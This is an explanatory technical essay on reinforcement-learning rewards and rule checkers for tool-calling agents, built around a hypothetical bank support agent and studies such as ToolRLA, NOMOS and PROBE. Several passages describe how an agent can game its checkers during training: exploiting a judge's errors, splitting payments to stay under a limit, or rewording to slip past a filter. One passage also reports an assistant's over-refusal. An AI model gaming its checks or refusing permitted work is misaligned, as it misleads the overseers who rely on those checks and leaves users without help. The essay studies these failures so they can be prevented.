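Suppose the plumber's payment takes twenty turns, and the agent sends $40 instead of $400 in the nineteenth. The rollout fails, and GRPO gives every turn the same negative advantage, including the identity check and the request for confirmation.

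Some of this evens out. If all four rollouts in a group check the customer's identity in the same way, their advantages add up to zero, so the effects on that step roughly cancel. But training discourages a useful step if it happens to appear mostly in failed rollouts, and such accidents are more likely in long conversations.

An obvious solution is to score each turn. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, tried this on τ-bench's airline tasks by comparing each call with a reference solution. Their first scale made performance worse, so they revised it. Applied to the bank, the main scores would be:

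| Turn | Example | First reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | Pays Northgate Plumbing $400 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right tool, some arguments right | Pays Northgate Plumbing $40 | 0.5–0.99 | 0.5 or more |
| Look-up | Calls `get_account` | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other call that changes records | Escalates the $400 payment | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Call that returns an error | Leaves out the amount | −0.1 | −0.1 |

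The training method first compares each turn's reward with the rewards at the same turn in the other rollouts, which gives a turn advantage. It then calculates

advantage used for turn *k* = sum of the turn advantages from *k* to the end + outcome advantage

The outcome advantage comes from the final result, as in ordinary GRPO, and here it outweighed the smaller scores. In a group of four rollouts with two successes, a failed rollout has an outcome advantage of −0.87, while a look-up's own advantage was only about +0.05. In the researchers' analysis, the combined advantage for look-ups was −0.65, so training discouraged the look-ups that the reward was meant to encourage.

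Iterative Reward Calibration sets rewards from data instead of intuition. The researchers collected 5,952 rollouts and measured how strongly each kind of turn was associated with success. Exact matches were far more common in successful rollouts than in failed ones, so they kept their high reward. Look-ups were equally common in both, so their reward became zero. The procedure then checks whether the combined advantages point in the intended direction, and repeats if they don't.

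The researchers also reduced the influence of the final result on early turns. They multiplied it by 0.9 for each step back from the end, so in a twenty-turn conversation its weight at the first turn was about 0.12. They then added back 30% of the ordinary outcome advantage.

They trained on the original τ-bench airline tasks and tested on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, with four attempts at each. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, the results were:

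| Training | Success rate | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | not reported |
| Ordinary GRPO, final result only | 54.0% | 30% |
| Multi-turn method, final result only | 68.0% | 44% |
| Multi-turn method, first per-turn rewards | 54.0% | 28% |
| Multi-turn method, revised rewards | 69.5% | 53% |

A smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, started at 63.8%, fell to 57.3% with the first per-turn rewards and reached 66.7% with the revised ones. Rewarding only the final result gave 64.6%.

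The revised per-turn rewards clearly beat the first version, but their advantage over rewarding only the final result is uncertain. The larger model's gain of 1.5 percentage points amounts to only three of 200 attempts, although pass^4 improved more. The first version scored 14 points lower than rewarding only the final result. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of that gap to a lower learning rate, 25% to updates spread over uninformative turns, and 5% to updates in the wrong direction.

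The revised scale has two weaknesses for an organisation with rules. A required look-up gets no reward if agents usually succeed without it, so the reward, like a check on the final records, doesn't detect when an agent skips it. Partial credit can also reward a forbidden call. If the bank's agent paid $400 from the right account to the wrong payee, two of three arguments would match, and the formula would give that turn 0.83.

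### Critiques of single steps

*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used written critiques instead of numerical scores, and no stage used reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B attempted 500 τ-bench retail tasks five times each, and other language models checked every action for invented information, rule violations and wrong tools. The researchers used these judgements to train a small critic, which sees only what the agent could have known at that point. Qwen3-32B then repeated the tasks while the critic reviewed each action before it took effect. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller agent on the successful rollouts.

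A critique can catch problems that a comparison with reference calls cannot, such as a correct payment that the customer has not confirmed. The agent can then ask the customer to confirm before any money moves.

On retail tasks, the smallest agent's success rate rose from 7.2% to 26.1%, but ordinary rejection fine-tuning reached 27.6%. The critiques did improve consistency, with a pass^4 of 16.5% compared with 12.2%. On airline tasks, which the agent wasn't trained on, its success rate fell from 32.5% to 19.0%. These scores also don't measure whether the agent broke fewer rules.

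The critic itself may be more useful. When GPT-4.1 was used as the critic without special training, it rejected about two thirds of the correct actions it reviewed. The larger of the two trained critics rejected about 15%.

Reinforcement learning can also include corrections to single steps. In *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), Chen, Ding and colleagues addressed groups of rollouts that all fail, which give GRPO no learning signal. Their system finds the step that went wrong, has the model rewrite it, and trains on the rollout if it then succeeds. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, for example, the agent sometimes kept trying to call tools that only the customer could use.

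With Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO left the telecom success rate at 36.8%, while the corrections raised it to 61.4%. The rewritten step must rely only on information the agent could see, and without a check for this, success reached only 38.6%. The newer Qwen3.5-9B solved 92.1% of these tasks before training, and the corrections raised this to 96.5%, little better than GRPO's 95.6%.

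## Turning written rules into automatic checks

Rewarding an agent for following the bank's rules requires checking whether it obeyed them in thousands of rollouts. Staff can't read that many, so the bank needs to turn each rule into a test that a program or a model can run.

| Rule | What the checker needs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify identity before reading an account | The moment the chat software marked the customer as verified | No `get_account` call comes earlier |
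| 2. Pay only a payee the customer named | The customer's own messages | The "payee" argument appears in one of them |
| 3. Get confirmation before paying | The agent's question and the customer's reply | The customer agreed to this payment |
| 4. Give no investment recommendations | The agent's messages | A judgement about their meaning |
| 5. Escalate payments above $5,000 | The amount, and any call to `escalate_to_human` | No larger payment goes through, and the case reaches a person |

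Even the last rule leaves open whether payments should be checked individually or together. An agent could split a $6,000 payment into two of $3,000, and a test applied to each call separately would pass both.

### Testing calls against recorded facts

A program could check the payee rule by searching the conversation for the payee's name, but it must also check who wrote the text where the name appears. For example, `get_account` might return an old payment with the memo "customer approves transfer to Harbour Holdings". The name would then be in the rollout even though the customer never mentioned it.

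NOMOS, the rule-checking program by Yu and colleagues, handles this with a fact store, which records where each fact came from. Facts enter only from the customer's messages and from fields in tool results. The agent's own claims never enter, so the agent cannot satisfy a rule by writing that the customer has approved. Each rule consists of an identifier, a type, the tools it covers, a predicate (a yes-or-no test) and the policy sentence behind it. The bank's payee rule would look like this:

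```text
id:         BANK-02
type:       forbidden
tools:      send_money
predicate:  payee_not_named_by_customer
sentence:   "Pay only a payee the customer named."
```

A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its predicate is true. The other type, a "precondition", blocks a call until its predicate becomes true. If a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call, while a forbidden rule allows it. NOMOS therefore uses a precondition for confirmations. The customer's "yes" makes the predicate true, but only for the next change to the records.

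People write the list of available predicates, and a language model connects them to the policy:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. The model proposes rules for each clause, using only the listed predicates. It does this five times, and a rule needs a majority to survive.
3. A program compares each proposed rule with the tools' schemas, and repairs or rejects rules that cannot work.
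4. A program writes out the remaining rules with their source sentences.

In τ²-bench, 79 proposed rules for the airline became 10, and 53 for the retailer became 5. Most of the reduction came from merging duplicates, but checks in the third step also repaired or rejected 37% of the airline proposals and 13% of the retail ones. One proposed rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that log customers in. Another required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status. When Yu and colleagues repeated the process without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

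Other defects make a rule too weak. In tests on AgentDojo, one rule checked an argument named "recipient", but several of the tools it covered had no argument with that name, so the rule never refused a call to them. This gap let 15 of 105 attacks on a simulated Slack workspace succeed. The bank would have the same problem if its payee rule looked for "recipient", because `send_money` uses "payee".

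A rule can also work but misstate the policy. The airline's policy forbids changing basic-economy flights but lets customers upgrade the cabin, while the compiled rule blocks both. The rules that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand contain the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it.

The model also proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retailer's. Of the calls that the handwritten rules blocked, the compiled rules blocked 228 of 234 for the airline but only 153 of 190 for the retailer.

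A checker can use facts that the agent cannot see, such as the list of frozen companies from the earlier example. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* describes a checker that applies each proposed action to a model of the organisation's data and tests the result. It was 93.0% accurate. Such a checker is more useful for blocking calls than for training, because if the agent can't tell a frozen company from any other, a penalty may just teach it to make fewer payments.

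### Rules about order

The identity rule is about the order of events, which temporal logic can express:

(not get_account) W verified

W means "weak until". The formula forbids `get_account` until the customer is verified, and forbids it altogether if that never happens. The escalation rule also needs something to happen later:

G (request above $5,000 → F escalate_to_human)

G means "at every point" and F means "now or at some later point". *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) scores tool-call records with formulas of this kind. A program can detect a breach of the first formula as soon as the early call appears, but a breach of the second only when the conversation ends. This delay limits live checks but not training, where the checker scores finished rollouts.

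Simple checks can enforce most rules. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined 126 requirements from three benchmarks and judged that programs could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Five of the 93 needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, and the rest needed only simple checks, mostly on a tool call's arguments. In τ²-bench, programs could enforce 42 of 51 requirements. A language model wrote one of the three benchmarks' policies, so the 74% figure is only a rough guide to real companies' rules.

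### Constraints for a solver

Some rules combine several conditions. For example, an airline may decide whether a customer can cancel based on the booking time, cabin, insurance and reason. Rules like this can be checked with a constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) translates τ²-bench's airline rules into such statements. Before a tool call runs, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation, and the solver tests whether the call could be allowed given those facts and the rules.

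The translation took four attempts. Code requested directly from a language model had syntax errors and incomplete rules. Returning the errors to the model fixed the syntax, but many rules were still missing. An automated-reasoning tool from Amazon produced about 600 lines that covered roughly 95% of the policy, by a language model's estimate, but many of the rules were too loose. The final version needed custom instructions and manual corrections.

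A simplified version of the bank's payment limit shows how a rule can be too loose:

amount ≤ 5000 → allowed

This says that payments up to $5,000 are allowed, but it says nothing about larger ones. For a payment of $6,000, the solver can set "allowed" to true without contradicting the rule. The corrected version works in both directions:

amount ≤ 5000 ↔ allowed

The researchers found the same error in the Amazon tool's translation of the airline's 24-hour cancellation rule. The translation permitted cancellations within 24 hours but did not forbid later ones.

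With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the solver reduced the share of record-changing calls that were invalid from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct calls. Its overall success rate rose slightly and became more consistent, falling by 26% between pass^1 and pass^4, compared with 40% without the solver.

The solver always gives the same answer for the same facts, but a language model supplies those facts. If the model wrongly records that the customer confirmed a payment, the solver will approve the payment. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems (2026)*, which uses a different logic language, also states that enforcement depends on facts that accurately describe what happened.

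### Rules about what the agent says

The ban on investment recommendations is a rule about meaning. Hong and colleagues considered similar rules, such as those on tone and made-up information, unsuitable for programs to check. Training rewards can still include such rules. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026), for example, included regulatory compliance in the reward for a financial-advice agent.

One inexpensive option is a keyword filter followed by a classifier. The filter searches the agent's messages for words such as "invest", "shares" and "fund". The classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, then decides which flagged messages are recommendations. It should clear "I can't advise you on shares", which contains a keyword but gives no advice.

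However, the classifier never receives a message that the filter misses, such as "Most people in your position would move their savings into technology". If recommendations help the agent score well on its tasks, GRPO will reinforce whatever wording escapes the filter. The bank could watch for this by also sending the classifier a random sample of unflagged messages.

Another option is to make the rule narrower. Hong and colleagues discuss an airline rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could enforce a cruder version that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This version is easy to check, but it would deny compensation to customers who ask in other words.

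### How accurately language models judge compliance

A judging model takes a rule and a rollout as input and returns a verdict. It can in principle apply any rule, but its verdicts can be wrong even when they are consistent.

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play customers who provoke a flight-booking agent into breaking its rules. Programs checked 16 of the 20 rules, and a language-model judge helped to check the other four. On 208 cases involving those four rules, the judge matched the verdict of two human annotators only 39.6% of the time. The annotators, who also wrote the study, almost always agreed with each other. In a separate test, repeated calls to the judge agreed on more than 90% of verdicts, so asking it twice would not have revealed the problem.

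The judge did worst on the rule requiring confirmation before a change, where every violation it reported in the human check was a false alarm. Training with GRPO then exploited this weakness, and the number of confirmation violations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302. A program that checked the same rule confirmed none of them.

The model in this experiment earned rewards for finding violations, so false alarms increased its reward. A support agent would earn its reward when the judge finds no violations, so training could instead reinforce violations that the judge misses.

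Stronger judges can overlook most violations too. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance (2026)*, a committee of Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 agreed with human reviewers on 24 of 30 ClawsBench runs, but caught only one of the five runs in which the reviewers had found violations. A judge that approved every run would have agreed with the reviewers on 25, so overall agreement is a poor measure when violations are rare. The sample is small, and the two reviewers initially disagreed with each other on three runs.

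Judging models do better with narrow questions and complete evidence. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR (2026)* compared the verdicts of three judging models with human labels on 200 cases from coding agents. The models agreed well with people on simple checks, such as which files the agent had read, but struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions over a long log.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Some types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A mid-sized judge model given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34–76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the original runs equally often because the text it received was identical. When instructed to check each step, the same model caught every fault of these types and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. Real violations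 may be less clear-cut than inserted faults.

The wording of the rules also affects the verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant? (2026)* reworded policies without changing their meaning and found that this changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the judges' normal variation. Editing the bank's policy for style could therefore change the reward.

### Choosing a checker for each rule

| Checker | Best suited to | Same verdict every time | Running cost | How training could exploit it |
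|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates on recorded facts | Amounts, payees, records | Yes | Microseconds per call | Splitting a payment to stay under the limit |
| Temporal logic | Order of recorded events | Yes | Very low | Taking a required step but ignoring its result |
| Solver, with facts extracted by a model | Several interacting conditions | Only if the facts are the same | Model calls to extract the facts | Wording that leads to a wrong fact |
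| Keyword filter and classifier | Forbidden statements | Yes, if the classifier is fixed | Low | Wording that the filter misses |
| Judging model | Any rule, with varying accuracy | No | At least one model call per rollout | Violations that the judge overlooks |

Judging 6,000 training rollouts with a separate question for each of the bank's five rules would take 30,000 model calls. Once its rules exist, NOMOS takes about 3 microseconds per tool call. Creating the airline rules with a commercial model cost $1.02, not including the work of writing the predicates.

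The bank could use programs to check identity, payees and payment limits, and use the judging model only where programs fall short. Investment advice needs the model, while confirmation needs both the model and a program. A program can check that the customer said "yes" before the payment, but the handwritten rules of Yu and colleagues do not check whether the agent first listed the details. An agent trained with such a checker as its reward could learn to ask "Shall I go ahead?" without mentioning the amount.

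### Testing the checker before training

A checker that wrongly refuses a payment in live use causes a problem for one customer, but the same error during training lowers the reward of every rollout with a similar payment, so the agent learns to avoid such payments.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* recommends running the untrained model's successful rollouts through the checker before training and looking at every change to the records that the checker refuses. This test picks out 26 of the 71 successful but violating AgentDojo rollouts mentioned earlier. In those 26, the checker refused the action the task required.

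In the banking task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. The rule allowed payments only to payees the user had identified or had dealt with before. The checker applied the rule as written, so the conflict with the task came from the rule itself. In other cases, the user asked for a calendar event or a shared file without giving details such as the title or the file's identifier. There was also a plain checker error in a task outside the training set. The user asked to "add an event", but "add" was not among the twelve words and phrases the checker recognised as a request.

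Training went ahead with the rules unchanged, so the 26 rollouts could not be used as examples of good behaviour. They included the only successful uses of the banking payment tool, so the agent had no approved example of a payment. The support agent could face the same problem when a customer says "pay the company on my last invoice". Before training the agent, the bank would need to decide whether this request counts as naming the payee.

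Yu and colleagues used a similar test on a telecom policy that told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler had turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same predicate also covered the tool for restoring a phone line but blocked none of its 44 calls, so only the predicate's link to the payment tool needed fixing.

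This test cannot find violations that a checker misses, so a checker that approves everything would pass it. The bank could find some of these missed violations with Mohammadi's method of inserting faults into correct rollouts. In the rollout of the plumber's payment, for example, it could move the account look-up before the identity check, change the payee, delete the customer's "yes", raise the amount to $6,000 or add a tip about a technology fund. A good checker should flag each altered rollout and approve the original.

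The model may still find new weaknesses in the checker during training, as it did in *PROBE*. The bank could therefore run a second checker that doesn't affect the reward and compare the two scores throughout training. If the first score keeps rising while the second stalls or falls, the model is probably learning to satisfy the first checker instead of following the rule.

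## Scoring correctness, efficiency and compliance together

GRPO needs a single reward for each rollout, so the bank has to combine its checkers' results with a task score. The closest published case is ToolRLA, the financial-advice agent that Liu trained. Like the bank's support agent, it uses private tools and must not recommend investments.

### A financial-advice assistant

More than 80 investment advisers use the assistant and send it over 1,200 questions a day. It has 15 atomic tools, which each do one thing, and 5 composite tools, which bundle several look-ups. For example, `GetClientOverview` returns a client's holdings, fund profiles and recent transactions in one call. The assistant must not guarantee returns, recommend individual shares or make up data. Privacy rules required a model that runs locally, so Liu used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model.

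Training had three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning** used 4,200 rollouts. Other language models wrote about 60% of them, advisers and compliance officers wrote about 25%, and the rest came from the previous system's logs. Liu ran the examples in a sandbox and discarded the 18% that contained invented tools or malformed arguments.
2. **GRPO** used more than 10,000 questions, with eight rollouts for each.
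3. **Preference optimisation** used 2,038 pairs of answers that compliance officers had judged.

### The reward

The GRPO stage adds up four scores:

reward = format + correctness + efficiency + compliance

- **Format** is 1 if the output is well formed and spells the tool names correctly, and 0 otherwise.
- **Correctness** is name × coverage × accuracy. Name is 0 if the agent calls any tool that doesn't exist, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the required tools that the agent called. Accuracy measures the arguments on a scale from 0 to 1.
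- **Efficiency** is 1 if the agent takes as few steps as the best known rollout, and it falls towards 0 as the agent takes more.
- **Compliance** is −10 if the checker finds a violation, and 0 otherwise. The checker searches for forbidden phrases and then applies a small classifier to subtler cases, such as implied forecasts.

Suppose an adviser asks whether a client has made any large redemptions (withdrawals from a fund) in the past 30 days. One call to a transaction tool, with the client's number and the period, is enough to answer. Four possible rollouts would score as follows:

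| Rollout | Format | Correctness | Efficiency | Compliance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right call, accurate answer | 1 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Right tool, but a period of 365 days | 1 | 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Wrong tool: looks up a fund instead | 1 | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Right call, accurate answer, and a promise of 8% a year | 1 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | −10 | −7 |

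A compliant rollout never scores below 0, and a rollout with a detected violation never scores above −7. The agent therefore can't make up for a detected violation by doing the task well.

### Why a wrong tool should cancel good arguments

Suppose the bank adds a tool called `request_money`, which asks someone else to pay and takes the same arguments as `send_money`. The agent should send $400 to the plumber. In one rollout it calls `request_money` with the right values, and in another it calls `send_money` but names one argument "amount" instead of "amount_usd".

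A reward could add 0.4 for the right tool, 0.3 for the right argument names and 0.3 for a fully correct set of arguments and values. A call to the wrong tool with fully correct arguments would then earn 0.6, while a call to the right tool with the wrong argument names would earn only 0.4. If no other rollout in the group scored higher, GRPO would make the wrong tool more likely. ToolRLA prevents this by multiplying the component scores, so calling the wrong tool makes coverage 0 and therefore correctness 0.

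When Liu added the partial scores instead of multiplying them, the tool error rate rose from 15% to 22% and task completion fell from 88% to 80%. Adding them was no better than using a simple pass/fail reward, which gave no partial credit and led to a 21% error rate and 82% completion.

*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on public benchmarks. Its reward uses the weights in the example above, but gives credit for argument names only if the tool is right, and for values only if both are right. On API-Bank, a test of tool calls, the model trained with this reward reached 72.19% accuracy, compared with 65.33% for an additive reward and 64.82% for a pass/fail reward. These runs also used a schedule that selected training tasks near the limit of the model's ability. Without the schedule, the advantage over the additive reward shrank from about 7 points to about 2. On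 a second benchmark, BFCL V3, the advantage was 2 to 3 points with or without the schedule.

The gated reward in *MATCH* has one advantage over ToolRLA's product. If the agent picks the right tool but gets every argument wrong, the product is 0, the same as for a wrong tool. The gated reward still gives 0.4, so the model can learn to choose the tool before it learns to fill in the arguments.

Studies disagree about whether partial credit helps when there is no such gate. *ToolRL* (2025), the source of the additive reward in the *MATCH* comparison, found that finer scoring worked better than coarse scoring. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) found the opposite. Its pass/fail reward gave an average accuracy of 84.8% on an earlier version of BFCL, compared with 82.6% when wrong calls could still earn 0.2 for the right format and another 0.2 for the right tool name. The researchers suspect that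 the model learned to collect the partial credit without getting the whole call right.

Multiplication also makes the reward fragile. If the accuracy score is zero, correctness is zero too, however well the agent chose its tools, and the rewards for compliant rollouts then differ mainly because of their length. ToolRLA's sandbox uses a copy of the company's data, and a renamed field in one of the company's systems once set the accuracy score to zero for two days.

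### Discouraging unnecessary calls

ToolRLA's coverage score does not penalise extra calls, so an agent could get full coverage by calling every tool. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a chemistry agent with a reward of this kind. The agent averaged 18.33 calls per question when only 3.15 were needed, and half of its calls were repeats. In 97% of attempts, it used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer. When the reward also accounted for unnecessary calls, the agent's average fell to about 3 calls per question.

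The chemistry agent had no supervised fine-tuning before this experiment, which may explain why it went so far wrong. ToolRLA's agent did have this training, and removing its efficiency score had a milder effect. Tool errors rose from 15% to 17%, and task completion fell from 88% to 85%. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) reports a larger effect in another tool-using agent, which lost about 9 points across three benchmarks without its penalty for extra calls.

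The efficiency formula in ToolRLA is

efficiency = max(0, 1 − (steps taken − best number of steps) / best number of steps)

On a two-step task, one extra step halves the score and two extra steps reduce it to 0. This penalty is steep for an agent that handles money. If the bank's agent checked the account again before paying, it would lose as much reward as if it had got half the arguments wrong.

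The efficiency formula also needs an upper limit. Suppose a task requires two tools and the agent calls only one. Its correctness is 0.5, but the formula gives an efficiency of 1.5, so the total is 3, the same as for a perfect rollout. Liu gives the range of the efficiency score as 0 to 1, so the software presumably caps it. Anyone who copies the formula would need to add the cap.

Another weakness is that a rollout earns the efficiency score even if its answer is wrong. If every rollout in a group fails, GRPO may reinforce the shortest failure. *AdaTIR* (2026) avoids this by penalising extra calls only in rollouts that reach the correct answer. *SlimSearcher* (2026) checks correctness first and then multiplies the reward by an efficiency factor.

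Scoring coverage and efficiency requires someone to mark the necessary tools and the shortest route for each training question. If there are two good routes, the marked one may earn a higher reward. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores whether the output is well formed, whether the calls fit the schemas and run successfully, and whether the final answer is right, so any route that works can earn full credit. However, a forbidden payment can also run successfully, so the bank would still need its rule checkers.

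### What reduced the violations

Liu compared several methods on 500 questions from real use:

| Method | Violation rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 12.0% | 62% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.5% | 68% |
| GRPO with a pass/fail reward | 6.5% | 82% |
| GRPO with the compliance penalty and additive correctness | 6.2% | 80% |
| Full system, including preference pairs | 0.8% | 91% |

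The penalty seems to have made little difference. The gap between 6.5% and 6.2% is one or two answers in 500. The violation rate had already fallen from 10.5% to 6.5% with a pass/fail reward, possibly because made-up data counts as a violation and an agent that finds the right data has less need to make any up.

The large fall, from 6.2% to 0.8%, came when Liu both switched from additive to multiplicative correctness and added the preference stage. Multiplication affects how the agent chooses and uses tools but has no obvious effect on forbidden statements, so the preference stage probably caused most of the fall, as Liu also concludes. Measuring violations after GRPO with the full reward, but before the preference stage, would test this directly, but Liu does not report that figure. Liu says that removing the penalty increased violations, but not by how much.

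The penalty missed problems in one answer to the redemption question. After GRPO, the assistant correctly reported that the client had redeemed $500,000, but added that she might be losing confidence in the market and recommended monitoring her emotional state. Nothing in the data supported the remark about her confidence, and the recommendation suggested that the adviser should influence her improperly. The checker found no forbidden phrase, so the penalty did not apply. After the preference stage, the assistant reported only the redemption.

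A larger penalty would not have helped, because the penalty applies only to violations the checker detects, and the checker flagged fewer than 3% of rollouts after the first 1,000 steps of GRPO.

Liu tried penalties of 5, 10 and 20, and reports that 5 was too small and 20 was no better than 10. This is puzzling, because even with a penalty of 5, a perfect answer that breaks a rule scores −2, below every compliant rollout. All three penalties therefore rank violating rollouts last, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes much of the difference in size. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, which uses the reward only to select and rank rollouts, the size of the penalty doesn't matter. Liu gives no violation rates for the three settings, so the reported difference could be due to chance.

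### Preference pairs from compliance officers

To build the preference pairs, Liu took 2,500 real questions on sensitive topics, such as expected returns, market forecasts and client privacy, and generated four to six answers to each. Two compliance officers judged the answers, and a third settled disagreements. The work took about three weeks part-time. The first two officers agreed 84% of the time, so even experts sometimes disagree about which answers comply.

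The first version of the trained assistant was too cautious, with an over-refusal rate of 8%. When most pairs reject an answer for being too bold, the model can learn that the more cautious answer is always better. Liu added about 300 pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to an overcautious one, and raised β, the setting that holds the model close to its starting point, from 0.1 to 0.2. Over-refusal fell to 1.5%, but Liu doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. If these rates applied to all 1,200 daily questions, needless refusals would have fallen from 96 a day to 18.

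For its rule on investment advice, the bank could ask its own compliance officers for similar pairs, including some that reject an overcautious answer.

### How far the deployment figures can be trusted

After the new assistant replaced the old system, advisers had to retry 9% of requests, down from 28%, and abandoned 14%, down from 35%. The average consultation took 7 minutes instead of 12, and advisers' satisfaction rose from 3.1 to 4.3 out of 5.

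However, Liu changed the architecture as well as the training. The old system used separate models to identify the request, extract its details and choose a tool, and it could not recover if one of them made a mistake. The new assistant is a single agent that can read an error message and try again, and its composite tools reduce the number of calls. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

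The compliance result has less support from live use than Liu's summary suggests. The summary presents the fall in violations from 12% to 0.8% as a deployment result, but the same two figures appear in the results for the 500 test questions, and the table of live results contains no violation rate.

Some other figures are hard to reconcile. Liu credits the preference stage with raising task completion from 88% to 91% in one place, but credits three months of retraining on live failures in another. Liu also analyses 200 failures from the test set, although a completion rate of 91% on 500 questions would leave only about 45. Repeated runs might explain the difference, but outsiders can't check because the test set contains private data. ToolRLA also did well on two public benchmarks, including 71.8% on API-Bank compared with 67.1% for GPT-4, but these benchmarks measure tool use rather than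 compliance.

### Multiplying by compliance instead of subtracting a penalty

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained a support agent for the referral programmes of a company that rewards customers for inviting friends. It has seven tools, none of which can change a customer's records. One version of the reward multiplies the score for the answer by

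0.4 + 0.6 × g

where g is a compliance score from a judging model. With full compliance, the multiplier is 1. With g at 0, an answer worth 0.9 keeps 0.36, which is still more than a compliant answer worth 0.3. ToolRLA's penalty would rank the violating answer last.

The judging model gives full marks to every answer that breaks no rule, so the agent gains nothing on this score by refusing a permitted request. Adding the multiplier reduced the share of answers that a separate judging model flagged from 26.7% to 17.2%. The agent also answered in 79.8% of cases, up from 70.0%, so it did not improve by avoiding questions. The flagged answers include both unsupported claims and rule violations, and Stoianov and colleagues don't say how much each fell.

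They then changed the main part of the reward to give more weight to factual accuracy, which reduced the share of flagged answers to 12.3%. Next they replaced the general compliance score with ten specific, separately weighted checks and a penalty for not addressing the customer's request. The checks came from errors that professional reviewers had found in 674 answers, such as confusing the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. The share of flagged answers fell to 8.1%. This fits the earlier evidence that judging models do better with narrow questions.

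Elkoussy and Perez use a weighted sum instead: 0.5 for compliance, 0.25 for a correct answer and 0.25 for staying close to a reference sequence of tool calls. If each part runs from 0 to 1, an agent that breaks the rules but gets full marks on the other two parts scores 0.5, the same as an agent that obeys the rules and gets nothing on the other two. For the bank, this would make it too easy to offset a rule violation with a correct and efficient answer.

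Stoianov and colleagues also have better live evidence than Liu. In a nine-day trial, they randomly assigned customers to different agents, including two versions of the same model. One had learned by imitating a stronger model, and the other had been trained with GRPO using the final reward. Professional reviewers found critical errors in 3.1% of the imitation-trained agent's conversations and 0.9% of the GRPO-trained agent's. Because the two agents ran at the same time and started from the same model, the difference is much easier to attribute to training. However, critical errors are not the same as rule violations, and the trial did not test an agent that can move money.

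## Why a penalty can lose its force or stop the agent acting

In ToolRLA, a penalty of 20 worked no better than a penalty of 10. One likely reason is that GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, and a larger penalty widens that spread.

### Why doubling the penalty changes so little

Suppose the bank's agent attempts the plumber's payment eight times. Every attempt pays the right amount to the right payee and earns 3 points, but one skips the confirmation and loses a penalty of P points. The mean reward is then 3 − P/8. Each of the seven compliant rollouts is P/8 above the mean, and the violating rollout is 7P/8 below it, so

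standard deviation = √[ (7 × (P/8)² + (7P/8)²) / 8 ] = √7 × P/8

advantage of the violating rollout = −(7P/8) / (√7 × P/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

The penalty size, P, cancels out, so the violating rollout has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 1,000, and each compliant rollout has an advantage of +0.38.

A larger penalty does affect how GRPO ranks the compliant rollouts. Suppose one of the seven makes a needless look-up and earns 2.5 points instead of 3. The advantages become:

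| Penalty | Compliant and efficient (6 rollouts) | Compliant, needless look-up (1) | No confirmation (1) | Value of one task point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.42 | +0.11 | −2.63 | 0.61 |
| 10 | +0.40 | +0.25 | −2.64 | 0.30 |
| 20 | +0.39 | +0.31 | −2.64 | 0.15 |

Doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 hardly changes the violating rollout's advantage, but it halves the value of a task point, so the agent learns less about doing the task well. The rollout with the needless look-up has a positive advantage in every row, so training makes it more likely. If all eight rollouts had followed the rules, the same look-up would have had an advantage of −2.65, the same as paying without permission.

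The number of violations in the group matters more than the size of the penalty. If m of the eight rollouts break the rule and all eight do the task equally well, each violating rollout has an advantage of −√((8 − m)/m). That is −1 with four violations and −0.38 with seven. If all eight pay without asking, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing about the rule from that group. If all eight pay without asking but some are more efficient than others, GRPO reinforces the most efficient violations.

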